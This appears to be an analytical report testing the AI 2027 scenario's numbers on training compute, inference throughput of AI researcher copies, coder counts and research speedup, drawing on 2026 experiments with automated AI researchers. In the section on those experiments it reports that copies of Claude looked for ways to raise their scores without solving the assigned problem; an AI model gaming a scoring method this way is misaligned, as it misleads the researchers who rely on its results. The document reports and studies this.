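Colossus 2 would need between six and a half and eight and a half months to reach 10^28 FLOP. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. A separate calculation gives a slightly higher estimate of Colossus 2's output. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, then the largest, could do 23 such runs each month. Colossus 2 has about four times the computing power that Fairwater Atlanta had then, so by Lee's method it could do about 465 runs in five months, slightly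 fewer than the 500 that equal 10^28 FLOP.

Epoch expects its figures for record-holding sites to be correct within a factor of 1.3 about 80% of the time. If Colossus 2 were 1.3 times larger than estimated, it could just complete the run at 40% utilisation. Epoch may also have missed a large site, especially outside the United States. Epoch expects no datacenter to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

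OpenBrain, however, uses several linked campuses, so a real company's sites can be counted together. OpenAI uses a site in Abilene that Epoch expected to reach 1 million H100e in November 2026, and it shares two Fairwater sites with Microsoft. Fairwater Atlanta was due to have 740,000 by June 2026 and Fairwater Wisconsin 890,000 by February 2027. The three sites total 2.6 million, just enough even at 30%. A company could therefore own or rent the necessary hardware in early 2027, about a year after the scenario's date.

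OpenAI would still have to connect the sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, across more than one cluster of chips. But companies rarely link whole campuses into one training system, and Epoch AI knows only of cases smaller than the largest runs. OpenAI would also have to find other hardware for the work those sites were already doing, including Microsoft's.

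Agent-2's total of 2×10^28 FLOP by March 2027 is much harder to match. Reaching it would take an average of 1.9 million H100e for twelve months, at least half of what OpenAI probably used in 2026. If OpenAI still divides its compute equally between research and users, training this one model would use all the research compute, leaving none for experiments.

### How the scenario's authors graded it

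Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction for 2025 a "pace of progress" score. A score of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast, so a change expected within six months would have taken a year.

Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. A simple average over all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that compute counted only once, because they are much less sure what abilities a given amount of compute will produce than how much compute there will be. This gave 58–66%, which they summarized as about 65%. Averaging by category lowered their headline score, so they can't have chosen it to make the forecast look better.

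They found that compute growth was mostly on pace with AI 2027's predictions, though the largest training run may have been an exception. Some other measures lagged. For example, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

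When the group graded the scenario again later in 2026, it put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. The increase is hard to interpret because the group had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 compute figures. That removed the disappointing SWE-bench result and probably the doubtful training run, but also compute predictions that had done well. The new range is therefore evidence about progress in 2026, not a recheck of Dean's 2025 numbers.

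The group also wrote that it was increasingly doubtful whether a single figure for training compute determines what a model can do. Two models can share the same pre-training and differ greatly because of what came afterwards, and a company can keep adding to one model for years with no obvious point at which to stop counting the compute. A developer might therefore reach Agent-1's abilities with less compute than Agent-1 used, which makes the missing 10^27 run weaker evidence that AI is behind schedule. The scenario's own training totals are also a weaker guide to when those abilities will arrive.

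## How 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed was calculated, and what they add

Training a model depends mainly on how fast chips calculate, while running it usually depends on how fast they read from memory. When OpenBrain runs its trained models, Dean therefore counts terabytes (TB) per second instead of FLOP.

A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory. An H100's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read from memory, is about 3.6 TB per second, so a model with 5 TB of weights would take more than a second per token even if it fitted on one chip. The hardware also has to read each copy's KV cache, which stores the numbers, called keys and values, that the model uses to refer back to text the copy has already read or written.

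Copies on the same group of chips can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own cache. The speed is therefore:

tokens per second for each copy = bandwidth of the group ÷ (weights + number of copies × cache per copy)

Adding copies to a group slows all of them down. Giving the group more chips speeds the copies up, until the chips spend too much time exchanging data.

### The inputs and the reconstruction

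In early 2027 OpenBrain has about 7 million H100e and uses 6% of them, roughly 400,000, to run its AI researchers. Dean assumes this share consists of 4,000 large chips of the company's own design. Each has the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the bandwidth of 200, or 720 TB per second.

He gives the model 10 trillion "dense-equivalent" parameters, meaning that it takes as much compute to run as an ordinary network of that size that uses every parameter for every token. He starts from an estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o and multiplies by the square root of 1,000, because the new model has about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. That gives 6.3 trillion, which he rounds up to 10 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up 5 TB.

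For the cache, Dean assumes that a copy has 20,000 tokens of text in view on average, and that the network has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. He also assumes a tenfold reduction in its size from a common technique in which parts of the network share cached data. This gives a cache of 25 gigabytes per copy.

The table applies the formula to all 4,000 chips. The first and last rows are the two extremes Dean worked out for 1,000 chips, scaled up by four.

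| Chips per group | Copies per group | Data read per token | Tokens per second for each copy | Multiple of human thinking speed | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 16 TB | 45 | 3.5 | 1.76 million |
| 4 | 300 | 12.5 TB | 230 | 18 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 17.5 TB | 411 | 32 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.25 TB | 1,370 | 105 | 4,000 |

The third row is a reconstruction of the scenario's workforce, since neither Dean nor AI 2027 shows how OpenBrain would arrange the chips. A group of ten chips reads 7,200 TB per second. To produce one token for each of 500 copies, the group must read 5 TB of weights and 12.5 TB of cache, so each copy produces about 410 tokens a second. Four hundred such groups run 200,000 copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another of the scenario's supplements, also gives 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second, but assumes slightly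 more hardware, 5% of 10 million H100e.

Dean's table has a different combination for early 2027, 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. He doesn't show how the chips are grouped here either, but the formula gives exactly these figures with groups of four. For his next quarter, groups of six give 288 tokens a second and he has 290, so he probably used the same formula. The scenario's workforce is smaller and faster than Dean's, and produces nearly a fifth more total text from the same chips, but it needs groups of ten. At 411 tokens a second, each of the 250 layers has to finish in about 10 microseconds, including any exchange of data between the ten chips.

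Most of the reading in the third row is cache, so the result is most sensitive to the 20,000-token average. A copy working on a large program may need far more text in context. If the average were 100,000 tokens and nothing else changed, speed would fall to 107 tokens a second, about eight times human speed. Better cache compression would increase speed.

### Whether the chips can calculate fast enough

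Dean's formula leaves out the arithmetic needed to produce each token, which is about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The workforce produces 82 million tokens a second, so a model that uses all 10 trillion parameters for each token needs about 1.6×10^21 FLOP per second. The 4,000 chips can perform at most 4×10^20 16-bit FLOP per second, a quarter of that.

Lower precision helps, but not enough to run all 200,000 copies. If the chips' speed doubles at 8 bits and again at 4, their peak speed just equals what the full workforce needs. At 40% utilisation, the chips could support only about 80,000 copies at 30 times human speed.

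The scenario's numbers roughly work for a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, though they fail for a dense one. Dean's example has 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active, and he treats it as equivalent to a dense model with 10 trillion. It needs only a quarter of the dense model's arithmetic per token. But its weights take up 10 TB, and 500 copies working on different things together use nearly all of them. Each token then requires reading 22.5 TB, which lowers the speed to 320 tokens a second, or 25 times human speed. The arithmetic takes 40% of the 8-bit peak, which is plausible.

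### The chip

Dean's projected chip has 60 times the silicon area of an H100 and 360 stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted directly on top of the processor. He estimates that it would cost $600,000, mostly for memory, because OpenBrain would pay no other company's profit margin on the design. Matching its bandwidth would take about 38 of the Nvidia chips he expected for 2027, at $100,000 each.

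His memory figures are inconsistent, because the table lists 17.8 TB per chip but 360 stacks of 24 GB hold only 8.6 TB. The lower figure rules out the slow extreme, which needs 16 TB on a single chip. It doesn't affect the 200,000 copies, because the group of ten chips needs 17.5 TB and would still have 86 TB.

The timing is harder to accept. Dean expects leading companies to automate the design of specialised chips during 2027, yet his table has 4,000 of them in use in the first quarter of that year. Chips running in March 2027 must have gone into production well before Agent-3 existed to help design them.

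Without the projected chips, OpenBrain could still run many copies, but more slowly. Four hundred thousand ordinary H100s have half the total bandwidth of the projected chips, which is a modest loss, but it is difficult to concentrate that bandwidth on one group of copies. Seventy-two of Nvidia's B200s together read 576 TB per second. Reading 5 TB of weights at each step limits each copy to 115 tokens a second, nine times human speed, however few copies the chips serve. To match one group of Dean's chips, 900 B200s would have to work as a single machine. A smaller model would avoid this problem, and Dean expects OpenBrain to use a range of smaller models for some of the work.

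### Tokens and thinking

The figure of 30 times human speed measures only how fast a copy produces text. A copy may use more words on a problem than an engineer would, or quickly pursue a wrong approach. A program that takes an hour to run takes an hour whether a copy or an engineer runs it.

Agent-3 also makes the unit doubtful, because in the story it no longer reasons only in text. It passes long lists of numbers from one step to the next, and these can hold more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. One step of such a model might be worth far more than one step of a person's inner speech, or hardly more, and nobody knows how to convert between them.

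Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid the problem by defining a superhuman coder by its results. Whatever its thinking speed, it must finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best coder takes, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. They exclude time spent waiting for experiments. They also point out that AIs don't sleep, so 30 times faster is arguably 60 or 100 times faster over a week, but Kokotajlo chose not to raise the forecast to account for this.

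### From 200,000 copies to 50,000 coders

Under this definition, AI 2027 counts 200,000 copies as only 50,000 coders, because one agent can consist of several copies working together. In the simplest case, the copies all attempt the same task and the agent keeps the best attempt. OpenBrain ends up with fewer agents than copies, but each agent's work is as good and as fast as the definition requires. Fifty thousand is also about 30 times the number of human researchers the authors expect OpenBrain to have, which implies a research staff of around 1,700.

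But the scenario's note on this sentence gives a different ratio. According to the note, each coder uses the equivalent of roughly eight copies of Agent-3, whereas 200,000 divided by 50,000 is four. At eight copies each, OpenBrain would have 25,000 coders, half the number the definition requires. AI 2027 doesn't derive either ratio from a test of how many attempts a model needs to equal an expert, so the 50,000 is much less well supported than the 200,000.

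### Why research goes only four times as fast

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster. They forecast that algorithms then improve about five times as fast as with humans alone, though the story uses four. This speedup applies only to algorithms, which they credit with about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from more compute. They say overall progress goes "roughly 2x" as fast, though a simple average of four for algorithms and one for compute gives 2.5.

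The main constraint is experiment compute, the hardware on which researchers test their ideas. By Dean's figures, OpenAI used about 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024, or ten for each of the 1,000 employees he assumes. In early 2027 OpenBrain uses 14% of its compute for experiments, about a million H100e, or 20 for each AI coder. Since a coder works 30 times as fast as a person, it has about a fifteenth as much hardware as a 2024 employee had for the same amount of work. Dean keeps the workforce at 6% of compute because additional copies would mostly wait for chips.

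The other constraint is research taste, the ability to decide what to study, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Agent-2 is only as good at this as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile, so human scientists still direct the work. In AI 2027, taste lags behind coding because feedback takes longer and there is less data to train on.

Kokotajlo and Lifland base their estimate on what a company could do differently if coding took almost no time. The largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from concentrating chips on the most valuable project. Today that would leave many chips idle while the team wrote its next experiment, but with fast coders the next experiment is ready almost at once. Running smaller experiments and wasting less compute on bugs and clearly failed runs each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2. More elaborate experiments contribute 1.1 to 1.5. However,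 copies of one model share blind spots, which could reduce the gain by up to 20%. Together the factors give 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland stress that their choice of five is a guess.

AI 2027 estimates that, at a later stage when AI does all of the research, making every researcher 30 times faster with the same chips would speed up progress by a factor of seven, while having 30 times as many researchers would speed it up by only a factor of three. If returns diminish smoothly, a tenth as many copies would still make progress about half as fast. These estimates suggest that a 50% error in the number of copies would change the plot little, and that an error in their speed would change it somewhat more.

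The evidence for the factor of seven is thin. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute, and their median answer was 60% of normal speed. The authors lowered this to 40% because work at leading companies needs more compute. If they had kept 60%, the factor would have been 14.

### The Amdahl's law objection

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If coding takes half of a research project, making it instantaneous only halves the project's length. Making coding 100 times faster would speed up a project fourfold only if coding took about three quarters of the time to begin with. The critics argue more generally that any step AI can't speed up, such as collecting data from people, limits the overall gain. If such a step takes 10% of researchers'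 time, research can become at most ten times faster.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes a fixed list of steps. They imagine an AI that is no faster than people at running experiments but far better at choosing them. A project that needs a third as many experiments finishes sooner even if each takes as long as before. They also expect AI-generated data to replace much of what companies now collect from people.

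The reply is sound, but it supports the scenario more in late 2027 than in March, because Agent-3 at first has mediocre research taste. The case for March has to rest on the list above, where plentiful coding labor changes which experiments a company runs and how many it wastes. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on the scenario, accepts that AI could reduce the resources each experiment needs by making fewer mistakes and watching experiments as they run. A factor of four seems reasonable on those grounds. The later factors of 50 and more depend on AI acquiring superhuman taste.

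### Evidence from 2026

In mid-2026, when nobody had a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast. He was choosing between very different figures. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk working without it. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at four on average, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Kokotajlo suspected they were overestimating, but the growth impressed him. He assumed that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, which would take about 21 months to reach at that rate.

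Experiments with automated researchers show more directly what copies can do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods, while the nine copies reached 0.97 in five days.

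They worked for 800 hours in total and cost $18,000, or $22 an hour. Anthropic says this covers both the tokens and training models in the experiments. Dean's budget for early 2027 comes to about $9 an hour for each copy, if it covers experiments as well as running the model. Neither figure is adjusted for how fast each copy works, but they are close enough that cost is no longer a strong objection to the scenario's workforce.

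Adding more copies is less straightforward. When Wen and colleagues let the nine copies choose their own approaches, most of them converged on a few ideas, and progress was slower than when each had a different starting direction. 200,000 copies could duplicate each other's work on a huge scale unless a person or another AI divides up the problem. The nine copies also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

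Results transferred better in a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic reported that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them, and that on deception the AIs closed 85% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 20% for human researchers. Both projects used problems that a computer can score, which is where one would expect AI to do best.

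The scenario may be most wrong about research taste, at least about which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems. Each participant chose which experiments to run on a single H100, for up to 40 hours of computing, and a separate AI wrote all the code, so coding skill made little difference. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months.

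An AI that gets the same result with less than half the compute eases the compute shortage that limits OpenBrain to a fourfold speedup. In AI 2027, AIs provide this help only after the superhuman coder arrives. On this evidence, they could provide it earlier or at the same time.

But the test was easier than real research, where nobody supplies a scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half. The quality of the models' final results, leaving aside the compute they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. None of the 540 solutions that the researchers had an AI classify contained a component new to the literature, though none of the human experts' solutions did either. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck, because they seldom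 repeated experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The estimated chance that improving taste alone would be enough to make AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose worthwhile problems, which they didn't test, improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments. Anthropic has a benchmark that tests something closer to choosing problems. A model is given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.
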